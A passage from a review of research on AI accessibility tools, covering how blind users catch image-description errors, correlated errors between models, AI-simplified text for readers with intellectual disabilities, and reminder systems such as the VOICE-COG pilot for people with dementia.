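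Touch and sound work well for catching errors about familiar objects. One participant's app identified a package as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the participant felt the cellophane wrapping and knew it was corn on the cob. Another could tell a can of beans from a can of tomatoes by shaking it. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives the example of a model that mistakes a cleaning product for shampoo, which most people would notice by smell. The paper's other example is a model that reads "6mg" as "8mg", an error that touch, sound and smell cannot reveal. These senses also don't help with a street sign or anything else out of reach.

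Users can often use context to catch answers that make no sense. People who often use text recognition know that "dot corn" means "dot com", and one of Alharbi's participants worked out that "Heetos" were Cheetos. Context doesn't help when the wrong answer is as plausible as the right one. Seeing AI read the date 10/01 on one participant's paperwork as a deadline of 1 October, when the document meant 10 January.

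Users can also check an answer against what they already know, but they often turn to an app because they don't know the answer. One participant tried Be My AI in a bar they knew well and noticed that it named brands the bar did not sell. *More Than Just Access* (2026), a newer interview study with BLV users, likewise found that checking was easiest when people already knew the subject. Prior knowledge can also make users doubt a correct answer. A school employee who had never come across a vending machine in a school's staff room didn't believe Be My AI's description of one until a colleague confirmed that it was there.

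Users also learn which mistakes an app tends to make, but this knowledge goes out of date. One woman in the study by Chen and colleagues remembered Be My AI as very bad at numbers at first and much better later. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang et al., 2025) lists constantly changing capabilities among the difficulties these tools create for blind people.

### Another photo, another tool or another person

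A second photo helps if the first was blurred or cut off the important part. If the two answers differ, the user has to decide which to believe. One blind or low-vision respondent to an American Foundation for the Blind survey had to take a job test that involved reasoning about pictures. They asked ChatGPT to describe the pictures, but the descriptions kept changing. The respondent did not get the job and thought the inconsistent descriptions might have been part of the reason.

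Users who check an answer with a second app may still not learn what is correct. One of Alharbi's participants photographed a room with two apps and could not tell from their answers whether an object was a clock or a hat. Another participant knew that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but could not use Seeing AI to check because the buttons had symbols instead of words.

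Testing the answer itself, when possible, is better than having a second model read the same text. One participant used Be My AI to read the extension number on an office phone, then called the number to see if the phone would ring. The call reached the school counsellor instead.

A sighted person can quickly answer most visual questions. One participant sometimes asked the drivers who picked them up what colour their shirt was, to check the app's answer. But sighted help is not always available, and people tend to ask for it only when something already seems wrong, so plausible mistakes often go unchecked.

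Checking also takes time. To check a chatbot's instructions for changing a computer setting, a blind person has to carry out each step, listen to what the screen reader reports and often undo the step. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that a check that takes a sighted person seconds can take minutes this way. One user repeated a chatbot's wrong instructions two or three times, thinking they had missed something. Checking every answer like this may take up most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

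### Two studies in which half the errors went unnoticed

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how well people catch mistakes. Of the 12 participants, three were totally blind, five had some light perception and four were legally blind. Each received 15 grocery items at home, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, and two flavours of the same canned drink. They photographed each item with URCam, an app the researchers had built, and judged whether the app had identified it correctly. They then repeated the task with all 15 items.

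URCam could only name an object or respond "Don't know", so it was much simpler than a vision-language model. It named the right item 76% of the time. On average, each person received about seven wrong answers in 30 trials and noticed 49% of them. They noticed when the app confused diced tomatoes with chicken broth, because broth sloshes. Two cans of the same shape and weight were much harder to tell apart.

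Participants were certain or very certain 84% of the time when they accepted a wrong answer and 90% of the time when they accepted a right one, so their confidence was almost no help in telling the two apart. They did not get better at catching errors with practice, although they decided faster in the second round. They caught 51% of the errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could be chance. Yet eight of the twelve disagreed that errors were hard to identify. People seldom learn about the errors they miss, so catching the obvious ones can make them think they catch nearly all of them.

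Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, found a similar share with newer tools and a very different task. They watched 12 blind screen reader users, 11 of them totally blind, work on spreadsheets with a chatbot of their choice, most often ChatGPT. Some analysed inflation figures and made charts, while others calculated and formatted students' marks. The researchers observed 18 errors. Fifteen were visual, such as a missing chart or a cell in the wrong colour, and about half of these went unnoticed.

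Half of 15 errors is only seven or eight, so the true share could be quite different. Every participant checked the chatbot's work, so carelessness does not explain the result. They inspected cells with the screen reader, asked the chatbot to explain itself and, in nine cases, gave its output to another AI tool. Some of these tools described only a screenshot, so they could not reveal mistakes in off-screen parts of the spreadsheet.

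Neither study reports separate results for people with low vision. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants had enough sight to help her judge the app's answers, so people with useful sight may average better than half.

### Why two models can agree on a wrong answer

In Perera's study, agreement between chats or between models sometimes gave people false confidence. Suppose two apps each misread 10 labels in 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about one label in 100, and they would probably give different wrong answers. Agreement would be strong evidence that the reading was right. But if both apps misread the same 10 shiny labels in the same way, comparing their answers will reveal none of the mistakes.

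Tests of language models show that their mistakes are far from unrelated:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went against it.
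- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Human forecasters typically score between 0.1 and 0.3.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Some models are also close relatives. Two of Meta's Llama models, one that accepts images and one that doesn't, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

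These tests used text, so the figures don't show how often two apps will misread the same pill bottle. A blurred photo could make the problem worse because every model would receive the same poor image. Two apps may also run the same model. When Chen and colleagues did their study, Be My AI used GPT-4o, so someone who checked its answer with GPT-4o in ChatGPT was using the same model twice.

Disagreement between tools is therefore more informative than agreement. If tools give conflicting answers to a factual question, at least one is wrong, but they may agree only because they share a weakness.

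### The undetected error rate

How often a tool misleads someone depends on its error rate and the share of errors the user misses. Multiplying the two gives the undetected error rate, which cannot be calculated from accuracy alone.

If an app answers 100 questions and gets 22 wrong, and the user misses half of those errors, 11 wrong answers go undetected. The 22 comes from the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, and the half comes from Hong and Kacorri and from Perera and colleagues. Nobody has measured the 11, which combines results from studies with different people, apps and tasks, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The diary participants were all experienced users of such apps, and beginners might miss more. But people at home know what is in their own cupboards, which helps them notice mistakes.

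In Hong and Kacorri's study, participants accepted an average of 3.67 wrong answers in 30 trials, an undetected error rate of about 12%. They accepted about 25.5 answers in total, so roughly one in seven of the answers they believed after checking was wrong.

A more accurate model may not lower the undetected error rate if users catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose a model gives 22 wrong answers in 100 and users miss 11 of them. If a new version gives only 14 wrong answers, but users trust it more and still miss 11, they are no safer than before. Better models may also make fewer obvious mistakes, in which case users would miss a larger share even if they checked as carefully as ever.

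The rate also counts a wrong colour and a wrong dose equally, so a study should report it separately for high-stakes tasks.

### Who reports being harmed

The best figures on harm come from a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, described in full in *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026). Between 1 July and 15 October 2025, 1,735 US adults answered it online, by phone or in American Sign Language. Of these, 1,070 had a disability or health condition and 665 did not. More than 15 disability organisations helped develop the questions.

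All respondents used AI at least occasionally, so the survey left out anyone who had given it up after a bad experience. Nearly three quarters had a university degree and 84% had a job. Only nine people reported an intellectual disability. The results may not hold for people with less education or less practice with technology.

The survey asked people who used AI to read text or describe pictures whether it had ever made a mistake that hurt them or made their life harder. The question covers annoyance as well as injury, and older text-reading tools as well as vision-language models. The table uses the counts from Hanuschock and Silverman's follow-up report, which excluded people whose other answers showed that they did not use such tools.

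| Users of AI description | Number | Reported a harmful mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLV | 290 | 61 | 21% |
| Sighted, with another disability | 168 | 14 | 8% |
| No disability | 164 | 15 | 9% |

Across the two sighted groups combined, 9% reported harm. Since sighted disabled people reported harm about as often as people with no disability, the higher figure for BLV users seems related to sight loss in particular. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that BLV users are less able to check a description against the picture, and that some use descriptions for more serious matters. One respondent, for example, used AI to help fill in tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. The AI gave wrong information that would have caused serious filing mistakes if a human had not checked it.

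A third possible reason is that the BLV users used the tools more often. About 51% of them had pictures or text described at least once a day, compared with 9% of the sighted users. The survey asked whether a mistake had *ever* caused harm, and people who use the tools more have had more chances to be harmed.

More frequent use alone could account for the whole gap in reported harm between BLV and sighted users. A rough calculation counts daily use as seven times a week, weekly use as once, and anything rarer as once a month. On that basis, BLV users average about four uses a week and sighted users about one. BLV users therefore used the tools nearly four times as often, but were only a little over twice as likely to report harm. The published shares for sighted users add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong, but correcting it would hardly change the result.

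The ability to check may still be important. BLV users may have avoided some harm by being more careful, and they could report only the mistakes they noticed. Someone who followed a misread instruction and felt slightly ill might never connect the two. The survey did not count uses, record the stakes of each task or test how many errors people noticed, so it cannot separate the three explanations.

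Another of its results does suggest that users miss errors. Disabled users of AI description were more likely than non-disabled users to rate it mostly accurate (59% against 52%), although the blind and low-vision users among them reported more harm. For automatic captions, non-disabled users gave the higher ratings. Silverman and colleagues take this to suggest that disabled people detect errors in captions more easily than errors in descriptions. A caption error often produces a sentence that makes no sense, whereas a wrong description can sound normal.

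### Do statements of uncertainty help?

The most obvious remedy is for the model to tell the user when it is unsure. Current models do this poorly, according to a study that Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues presented in 2025. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) includes an interview with Søgaard about the study. The team used a questionnaire for blind and visually impaired people to choose realistic tasks, then tested 13 freely available models. They deliberately included pictures and videos that lacked enough information for a reliable answer. The models often gave a plausible guess with no sign of doubt. Søgaard said the models repeatedly gave their most confident answers to the hardest questions.

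If that is right, a confident tone is a misleading guide to accuracy, yet users pay attention to it. One woman in the study by Chen and colleagues judged a description of a chart very reliable because it sounded factual and contained no "perhaps", though the chart was one of the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors.

Alharbi's participants disagreed about whether an app should give a confidence rating. One said that they would find a human reader if a document scored 80%. Another wanted the app to mark the uncertain passage, which would be more useful than a score for the whole page. A third doubted that an app could estimate its own accuracy, since it has no original to compare its reading with. Developers can answer this objection by testing whether answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time.

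Chen and colleagues tried showing people where models disagree. Fifteen participants, nine totally blind and six with some light perception, looked for unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. They got one description for some images and nine for others, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The nine descriptions came either as a list or as a summary that pointed out agreements and disagreements.

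Participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image as unreliable with a single description and 2.62 with the summary. With the summary, they correctly identified 63 false claims, up from 7, but also wrongly flagged 13 correct ones, up from 5. For example, one woman distrusted a correct statement about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it. Most participants liked the summary best, and many found the full list too much to remember.

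The improvement is large, but nine descriptions also contain more false claims than a single description. The study counted the errors people found, not the share they missed, so it does not show how much the summary would lower the undetected error rate. Participants also based 112 of their 118 flags on inconsistencies. An error that all three models shared would have appeared under "agreements", where people were least likely to question it.

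Chatbots can also display the reasoning behind an answer. Ten of Perera's 12 participants said this gave them more confidence, which is a benefit only if the answer is right. However, screen readers often skipped the controls for opening the reasoning. Researchers have seldom tested explanations of this kind with disabled people. *The Perceptual Gap*, a review, found that only 10 of 2,936 papers on accessibility tested methods of explaining AI with users.

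### Retaking the photo and calling a human

An app that cannot recognize an object in a photo can prompt the user to take another. URCam responded "Don't know" when its confidence fell below a set level. The participants, none of whom were experts in machine learning, reacted sensibly, usually by turning the object to show a different side and sometimes by moving the camera or putting the object somewhere less cluttered. But "Don't know" often led to another "Don't know", and about a quarter of the names the app eventually gave were still wrong. A stricter threshold would probably have prevented some of these errors but required more retakes. Hong and Kacorri did not test the app without the "Don't know" response, so they could not measure how many errors it prevented.

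A prompt is more useful if it includes instructions for improving the photo. Seeing AI reports which edges of a document are visible, and Alharbi's participants found this frustrating because they had to work out which way and how far to move the phone. One preferred Aira, a paid video assistance service whose human agents tell blind callers to move left, right or closer. The interviews did not test whether such instructions reduce errors.

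For the most important questions, the safest remedy is still to involve a sighted person. Eleven of Perera's 12 participants said they would do so for visual tasks. But many of Hong and Kacorri's participants preferred to check things independently, and having to keep asking a human takes away some of the independence that made the app attractive.

Users have little reason to request a human check when an error is plausible, and a hand-off triggered by the model's low confidence will miss errors made with high confidence. An app could instead offer a human check based on the subject, for instance every time it reads a medicine label. This would catch errors that both other triggers miss, but it would also interrupt many people whose answer was already correct.

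## Does AI-simplified text help people who find reading hard?

AI-simplified text helps adults in general understand difficult writing a little better, and biomedical writing considerably better. The evidence for people with intellectual disabilities is much weaker. A small test found only a modest benefit, and it used a model much older than today's chatbots. The most serious fault of simplified text is that it can leave things out, because a reader who struggles with the original is unlikely to notice that a condition is missing.

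### How a model simplifies a text

A developer can train a model to simplify text using thousands of originals paired with professionally simplified versions. Anyone can also ask a chatbot to rewrite a letter in short sentences, perhaps giving a reading level and an example. In both cases, the model does not work through the original's facts one by one, so it may leave some out.

Professionals simplify text by rewording sentences, explaining terms and cutting material, as well as replacing hard words. *Reading Between the Lines* (Khallaf, Eugeni and Sharoff, 2025) classifies the changes professionals made to Scottish care documents, election manifestos and charity newsletters. They replaced "conversation" with "talk", and changed "The money does not have to be paid back" to "You do not have to pay the money back". They explained terms such as "co-design" and added details the original left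 unsaid, so "wherever they live" became "wherever they live in Scotland". Much of the work, even for a human expert, is deciding what to leave out. The 21 health texts had about 184,000 words, and their simplified versions had about 30,000.

### Plain language and Easy Language

Plain language is clear writing for the general public that aims to keep a text's full meaning. Easy Language, also known as Easy Read or Easy-to-Read, is a simpler form for people with intellectual disabilities and others who have serious trouble reading. Its features include common words, bulleted lists, plenty of pictures and one idea per sentence, according to *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation* (2026). *Beyond Readability Metrics* (Kumar, Glazko and colleagues, 2026) reports that US plain-language guidance aims for a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level (roughly ages 11 to 14), while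 one guideline for readers with intellectual disabilities sets the limit at third grade (about age 8 or 9).

Spain's standard for easy texts requires people with intellectual disabilities to check them, according to *Prompt-Based Simplification for Plain Language using Spanish Language Models* (2025). A chatbot can copy the short sentences of Easy Language, but its answer reaches the user without that check. *A Multilingual Human Annotated Corpus of Original and Easy-to-Read Texts* (2026) notes that few studies have tested whether the rules of Easy Language work.

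Some simplified texts leave things out on purpose. The Austrian company capito grades its texts on the European scale for language learners, where A1 is the lowest level. Its easiest grade, A1–A2, contains "only the core information", according to *Senseful Consense* (2026). The company suggests this grade for health and safety information, among other uses. Somebody has to decide what counts as core, and they may leave out a warning that concerns one patient in a hundred, even though it is the most important information for that patient.

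Not everyone who finds reading hard wants less content. *Beyond Simplification* (2026) stresses that supporting readers with dyslexia does not mean lowering the intellectual level of a text. Many may do better with the full text in a clearer layout or read aloud. People with intellectual disabilities object to the same assumption. Barrows, Dutil and colleagues, writing for the US group Green Mountain Self-Advocates, point out that wanting plain language does not mean being unable to understand complicated information.

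### How a condition gets lost

Suppose a benefits office sends the letter in the first row of this table, and two chatbots simplify it.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Payments will continue during an appeal, provided that the claimant requests this in writing within ten days of the date of this letter. |
| Simplified well | You can appeal. You can still get your money while you appeal. But you must write to us and ask for this. You have 10 days from the date on this letter. |
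| Condition lost | You can appeal. You will still get your money while you appeal. |

Someone who reads the last version will not write to the office, and will learn about the condition only when the money stops. No strange word or odd claim in the text would make them suspicious. Readability formulas don't help either, because they count things like sentence length and syllables and would rate both simplified versions as very easy.

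Kumar and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they asked five people who write plain-language documents at US disability organisations to review GPT-4o's simplifications of 12 documents. One document defined second-degree murder as a killing through an act "imminently dangerous to another" that shows "a depraved mind". GPT-4o's version left out these conditions and said that the law "covers serious crimes like kidnapping, robbery, and more".

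Reviewers checked 12 documents that GPT-4o had simplified and found accuracy problems in 5 and information removed from 3. In 11, the model had left technical terms unexplained, although the researchers' prompt included guidelines from disability organisations. The reviewers did not grade human-written versions in the same way, so the study does not show how much worse GPT-4o was than a person. Newer models may do better.

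Simplified text can also be easy to read but meaningless. *SimplifyMyText* (Färber, Aghdam and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplification website that uses GPT-4o by default. Its sample text describes a picture-sorting program with a "top-5 error rate" of 17.0%, meaning that the right label was missing from the program's five best guesses 17% of the time. In the simplified version, the program made mistakes "17.0% of the top five times", which means nothing. An expert would spot this at once, but a reader who is used to finding texts difficult may assume the fault is their own.

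### Google's test with 4,563 adults

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google ran the largest test of whether simplified text improves understanding, reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025). They randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read short passages from 31 texts on six subjects, either in the original, in a version simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash, or in both. Only some people could look back at the text while answering questions. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would get about 20% right.

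Among people who could look back at the text, those who read the originals answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, and those who read the simplified versions answered 48.2%. The gain was largest on biomedical articles, at 14.6 percentage points. It was 5.5 points on finance, 3.8 on aerospace and computing, and 3.5 on law. Scores were lower when people could not look back, but the overall gain was still about 4 points.

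Readers of simplified text also reported less effort, rating the task 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale adapted from a standard workload questionnaire. Their confidence rose too, even in subject areas where their accuracy improved little. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor substitute for a test of understanding. Someone reading a lease could be worse off if they felt surer without understanding much more.

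The question with the biggest gain, 38 points, was about a lung disease. The simplified passage explained that emphysema "damages the air sacs in the lungs" and that fibrosis is scarring, which made it longer than the original (about 115 words instead of 90). It also mistakenly changed "increasingly recognized", which means that doctors identify the disease more often, to "becoming more common", which may not be true. Google had refined its prompt over 824 rounds, using another model to look for lost, added or distorted claims, but this did not prevent the mistake.

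The study sampled the general adult population, not people with cognitive disabilities. Participants had to be native English speakers or use English as their main language, and 86% were very or extremely confident about reading complex English. The researchers did not report how many had a disability. All were paid survey takers, who may have hurried.

People with intellectual disabilities might gain more than these adults, because scores tended to improve most on the questions that people found hardest with the original text. But they might gain less, because Google's simplified texts are still far more complex than Easy Language. The simplified lung passage, for example, contains the term "immunomodulatory factors" and a 30-word sentence.

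### A test with 18 people who have intellectual disabilities

In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024) tested 18 people from an Austrian educational programme for people with intellectual disabilities and 18 people without cognitive impairments, most of them current or former students. Each person read 12 German texts on a tablet. Some were originals, some had been simplified by capito's experts and some by a machine. No one read two versions of the same text.

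After each text, participants rated its difficulty and answered four multiple-choice questions with the text in view. The paper gives percentages only for all versions combined. For each version, it gives statistical estimates that account for differences between readers and between questions.

| Answers to questions | With intellectual disabilities | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct across all versions | 47.5% | 92.8% |
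| Original text | Hardest version | Harder than the human version |
| Human-simplified text | Easiest version | Clearly the easiest version |
| Machine-simplified text | Between the other two | Probably slightly harder than the original |

For readers without disabilities, the odds of a correct answer were somewhere between 1.2 and 5 times as high with the human-simplified version as with the original. The range is wide partly because the test was too easy for them. On 25 of the 48 questions, all 18 readers answered correctly, so those questions could not show any difference between versions. For readers with intellectual disabilities, the differences between versions were smaller. Even professional simplification helped them only modestly, and with 18 people the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

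The researchers wrote the 48 questions from the originals and human versions, without looking at the machine's output, so as not to favour it. But the machine had sometimes deleted the sentence that contained the answer, which made "Information does not appear in the text" the correct response. They had to remove 9 of the questions from the results for the machine versions so that these deletions would not raise the machine's score.

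The scores excluded nine questions that no reader could have answered from the machine's versions. This was a fair way to measure how readable the remaining text was, but it left out the machine's worst failure. Of the 48 questions, 36 were about details and 12 asked what each text was mainly about. All nine excluded questions were about details, so the machine had lost a quarter of the details that the researchers asked about.

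Simplified text may also have helped by keeping people reading. Participants with intellectual disabilities averaged 203 words per minute on first viewing, compared with 168 for the other group, because many skimmed or skipped text. They seemed to do this most with the original texts. Machine-simplified versions slowed them down about as much as human-simplified ones, perhaps because both looked like the easy texts they were used to.

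The system was a version of mBART, a translation model, that the researchers had trained on capito's texts. It predates current chatbots, and Säuberli and colleagues expected newer models to do better, which is very likely. But GPT-4o, a newer model, also left out information in the documents that Kumar's practitioners reviewed.

### Training a model on readers' own choices

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models what people with intellectual disabilities find easy to understand. They first trained three freely available models on German news sentences that professionals had simplified. The models then wrote several simplifications of new sentences. Fifteen people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities compared these in pairs and chose the one they understood better. Four experts in text simplification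 did the same.

The researchers then trained separate models on each group's choices using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the kind of sentence people chose and less likely to write the kind they rejected.

The choices of the readers with intellectual disabilities were close to random. When the researchers repeated some pairs of texts, these readers' agreement with their own earlier choices ranged from −0.05 to 0.30, compared with 0.38 to 0.76 for experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These readers also chose the text on the right about 63% of the time, although the researchers had randomised the positions.

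Training on these choices did not produce text that the readers with intellectual disabilities preferred. When the four most consistent readers compared sentences from the models before and after training, they picked the trained model's sentence between 30% and 58% of the time, and none of the three models did significantly better than chance. Experts significantly preferred one of the three models trained on their own choices, and a second if one dissenting expert was left out. But the expert-trained models predicted the choices of readers with intellectual disabilities no better than chance.

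These readers may still have real preferences. Two versions of a sentence, shown without the rest of the article, may be equally easy or equally baffling, and comparing them is tiring. Gao and colleagues suggest showing one sentence at a time and asking whether it is good. That would be less work, but it wouldn't fix another weakness in the design. The readers never saw the original sentence, so they could have preferred a version that was easier because it left out the difficult part. Scores on an automatic measure of how closely the output matched the meaning of professional versions fell for all six newly trained models.

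Work from 2026 has not settled whether current models help these readers. In *Towards Accessible Information Retrieval for Children With a Mild Intellectual Disability*, Weijers, Ooms and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and Llama 3 using five automatic scores. According to Kumar and colleagues, the team concluded that simple text is only part of what readers need, and that comfort and personalisation also matter. The Institute on Community Integration (2026), a research centre at the University of Minnesota, says the field still needs research on how people use plain language to make decisions.

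### Who should judge simplified text?

Most studies of automatic simplification ask experts or people paid to do small tasks online to judge the results. Säuberli and colleagues object that the texts are meant for neither group.

The best argument for using experts is that they can compare the simplified text with the original. Kumar's practitioners noticed the missing definition of murder because they knew the law. But experts can be wrong about what is easy to read. Säuberli and colleagues cite a German study by Bock and Lange in which 28 people with intellectual disabilities had hardly any trouble with negation and personal pronouns, which writers of easy texts often avoid.

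Kumar and colleagues also measured 33 documents that disability organisations had simplified themselves. The documents averaged a tenth-grade reading level, and only one met the sixth-grade target, yet the practitioners said the documents served their communities well. The formula may penalise necessary legal terms that the writers had explained, or the practitioners may overestimate what their readers can manage. The study did not test any readers, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

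Crowdworkers are cheap and plentiful enough to make a study as large as Google's possible, but their answers may not generalize to other readers. In Säuberli's study, readers without disabilities did slightly worse with machine-simplified texts than with the originals, while readers with intellectual disabilities did slightly better. Testing only one group would have been misleading about the other.

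Only the intended readers can show whether they understand a text, but their opinions of it are not a reliable guide. When Säuberli and colleagues tested people with intellectual disabilities, comprehension questions distinguished between versions of a text better than the participants' difficulty ratings did. Readers may also have reasons to hide their confusion. Gross explains in *Learning How to Write in Plain Language from Self-advocates* that when people with intellectual disabilities admit they don't understand something, others may use the admission to take away their right to vote or place them under guardianship. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, a US organisation run by autistic people, therefore works to build trust in its focus groups before expecting honest comments on a draft.

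Someone who knows the subject should check every condition and exception against the original, and the intended readers should answer questions about the simplified version. Researchers should write those questions from the original and, if the simplified version leaves out information needed for an answer, count that as a failure of the text.

One of the three organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed stopped using AI for plain language because checking its output took more time than the AI saved. In July 2025, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network publicly opposed any use of generative AI to write plain-language materials, partly because it can leave out important details.

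Rodgers argues the opposite in *AI Can Create Plain-Language and Easy-Read Versions of Every Written Material*. Rodgers is director of disability policy at Microsoft, which sells such tools, but the argument is somewhat persuasive. Most documents have no easy version, and a printed leaflet cannot answer questions. A chatbot can explain a term like "means-tested" privately and give as many examples as the reader wants. Rodgers also insists on human review, especially for texts about rights, benefits or the law.

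The article comes with an Easy Read version that Rodgers made with AI. The full article acknowledges that some organisations think these AI tools should not be used for accessible communication. The Easy Read version leaves this out, so the readers most affected by the dispute do not learn about it.

Human review is realistic for a published article, but not for a letter that someone gives to a chatbot at home. Follow-up questions help only if the reader knows what to ask, and the faulty version of the benefits letter does not mention the deadline. One of the organisations in Kumar's study puts the original text under the simplified text. A chatbot could do the same for each sentence, so that a friend or support worker could quickly check the ones that matter.

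## Can AI support memory and planning without taking over decisions?

Reminders and step-by-step prompts seem to help some people with memory or planning difficulties do more for themselves, but the studies are small and few compared the tool with a fair alternative. Such support can also become controlling. In interviews about AI safeguards, people with mild cognitive impairment resented limits that caregivers valued for people with severe impairment.

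### Four kinds of help and their costs

Someone may be able to take a tablet but forget to take it at eight o'clock. A reminder at the right moment solves that problem. But a person who hears fifty reminders a week may start ignoring them, and a badly timed reminder can make someone lose their place in another task.

Splitting a task into steps, such as turning "clean the kitchen" into "put the plates in the sink", helps people who struggle to plan or get started. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quote an autistic person with "task paralysis" who gave ChatGPT everything they had to do and asked it to set priorities. This works less well if the chatbot replies with twenty steps and three possible schedules, because the person then has to work out how to use them. *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (2025), an interview study of general users,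 found that ChatGPT helped people structure long-term goals, but that vague or overconfident advice sometimes left them more uncertain.

Prompting the next step helps people who lose track partway through a task, as many people with dementia or a brain injury do. But a prompt interrupts them if they were about to take that step anyway, and if it is vague, they also have to work out what it means.

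AI that drafts messages helps people who find it hard to organise their thoughts or judge their tone. One autistic worker quoted by Ma and colleagues wanted to write that they had already asked three times and that their users were furious. ChatGPT turned this into a calm request for a colleague to take the lead. The writer still has to check that the draft says what they meant, and anyone who asks for several versions also has to choose between them. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, based on seven focus groups of people with various disabilities, calls this extra work "accessibility taxes" on the time that AI saves.

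### The VOICE-COG trial

VOICE-COG is a programme of reminders and activities that runs on an Amazon Echo Show 8, a smart speaker with a screen. *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* (Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week pilot with 30 Australians aged 60 to 85. All of them reported a recent diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a smaller loss of memory or thinking that can precede dementia.

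The researchers randomly assigned 15 people to VOICE-COG and 15 to a control group. Each VOICE-COG user and a care partner met a psychologist by video and chose two or three goals, such as remembering appointments, taking medicine on time or writing a life story. The psychologist entered the goals and preferred times in a form, and the researchers loaded them into the software. The speaker then gave the prompts and recognised the spoken replies. The control group continued with their usual care and received a weekly dementia fact sheet by email.

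| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Eligible people who joined | 30 of 35 |
| Participants who completed the final questionnaires | 29 of 30 |
| Average adherence | 70% (from 29% to 100%) |
| Average usability score | 56.3 out of 100 (from 28 to 79) |
| Users who met their goals overall | 9 of 15 |
| Individual goals met | 25 of 37 |

The adherence figure is generous because a goal counted as used in any week when the person responded to one prompt about it, even if they ignored all the others. Users had chosen to receive between 7 and 52 prompts a week. Twelve of the 15 users wanted help with activities and appointments, the only kind of goal for which average adherence fell below the researchers' 66% target.

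The usability score comes from a standard ten-statement questionnaire, on which scores from 50 to 68 count as marginal. Eleven users said they would like to use the system frequently and ten found it easy, but eight felt they had to learn a lot before they could start using it. Yiannis and colleagues note that nobody has fully validated the questionnaire for people with dementia or for voice devices. The researchers withdrew the cooking helper after two weeks because responses were delayed and users had trouble moving through recipes by voice.

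The team measured success with goal attainment scaling, which scores how far each person met individual goals set in advance. Users and their care partners reported the results themselves. One of the 15 users dropped out, and nine of the remaining 14 met their goals.

### What a pilot of 30 people cannot show

The trial doesn't show that the speaker was the reason nine people met their goals, because the control group set no goals to compare with theirs. Choosing a goal with a psychologist, and knowing that someone will ask about it in three months, may be enough to change what a person does. A fairer comparison would be with a group that set goals in the same way but used a paper calendar instead of the speaker.

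The researchers could compare the two groups on 16 questionnaire scores covering mood, memory, everyday activities and the burden on care partners. Only one differed significantly. VOICE-COG users' scores for how often they used memory strategies rose about 5 points more than the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 10.1; p = .049, just under the usual cut-off of .05).

With 16 comparisons, a result like this could easily be chance. If VOICE-COG had no effect and the 16 scores were independent, the probability of at least one "significant" difference would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. The scores overlap, so the true probability is somewhat different, but the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons and themselves warn of false positives. Even if the difference is real, a talking reminder is itself a memory strategy, so people who own one may report using more strategies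 without remembering any better. The VOICE-COG group's ratings of their own memory ability hardly differed from the control group's.

The other 15 scores don't rule out a benefit from VOICE-COG. On a ten-point scale of difficulty with daily activities, its effect could plausibly range from an improvement of 1.1 points to a worsening of 1.6. Only a larger trial could narrow that range. That trial would also need a more typical sample, since 60% of these participants had been to university and the team recruited them through Facebook and a research database.

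Most research in this field is weaker. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of chatbots and talking robots for people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and their caregivers. Only eight were randomised, and 25 of the other 32 had a serious or critical risk of bias. Only eight of the 40 used language models or other generative AI. Speech recognition failure was the most consistently reported technical problem.

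### Boiling a plastic egg

A system can time its prompts better if it can detect what the user has done. *Vision AI-Based Gamified Cognitive Prosthesis for Executive Function* (Siow, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a camera system that guides people through boiling an egg in six steps. The system recognises the objects on the table, praises a correct step and shows the next one. After a mistake, it explains the correction and waits for the person to repeat the step. For safety, the test used a plastic egg, a plastic pot and a model cooker.

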